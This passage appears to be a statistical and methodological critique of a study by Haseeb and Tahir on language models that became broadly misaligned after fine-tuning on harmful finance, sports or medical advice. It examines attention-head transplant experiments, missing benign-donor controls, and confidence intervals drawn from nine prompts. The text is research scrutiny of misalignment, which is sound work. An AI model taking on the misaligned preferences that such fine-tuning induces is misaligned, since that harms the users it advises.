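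The transplant experiment lacks a benign donor. If heads from the harmless medical model restored the preference as effectively as heads from the finance model, the effect would reflect something common to fine-tuned models rather than shared misalignment. Moving random heads between the same models would test whether the effect is specific to the three selected heads.

The November preprint *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) includes a related control for moving activations between two training stages of a model. The researchers wanted to know whether an activation carries the digit to be carried in a sum, so they compared two sources from the other stage:

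carry effect = score with the opposite carry − score with the same input

Subtracting the score for the same input removes the disruption caused by moving an activation between models. Haseeb and Tahir's transplants all used the same input, so they don't allow this comparison.

The exploratory LessWrong post *Function vectors as a model diffing tool* reports a similar repair in another model with bad medical advice. But the same patch also raised an unrelated science score far more than random patches did.

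The free-writing test used nine prompts with 16 responses each. Haseeb and Tahir rightly calculated their intervals by resampling whole prompts instead of single responses, but such intervals tend to be too narrow with only nine prompts. The advantage over random heads was 42.8 percentage points for finance and 31.5 for sports, large enough to stay above zero if the intervals were somewhat wider. For the medical model it was 10.6 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 20.2, so a slightly wider interval could include zero.

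In the transplant experiment, each pair of models had eight or nine usable prompts, and recovery was positive on all of them. Even if those prompts were a random sample, the calculation used for held-out templates allows a true failure rate as high as 31% with eight prompts or 28% with nine. The claim that fine-tuned models share these heads is also based on only one training run for each kind of harmful advice, and every run started from the same original model.
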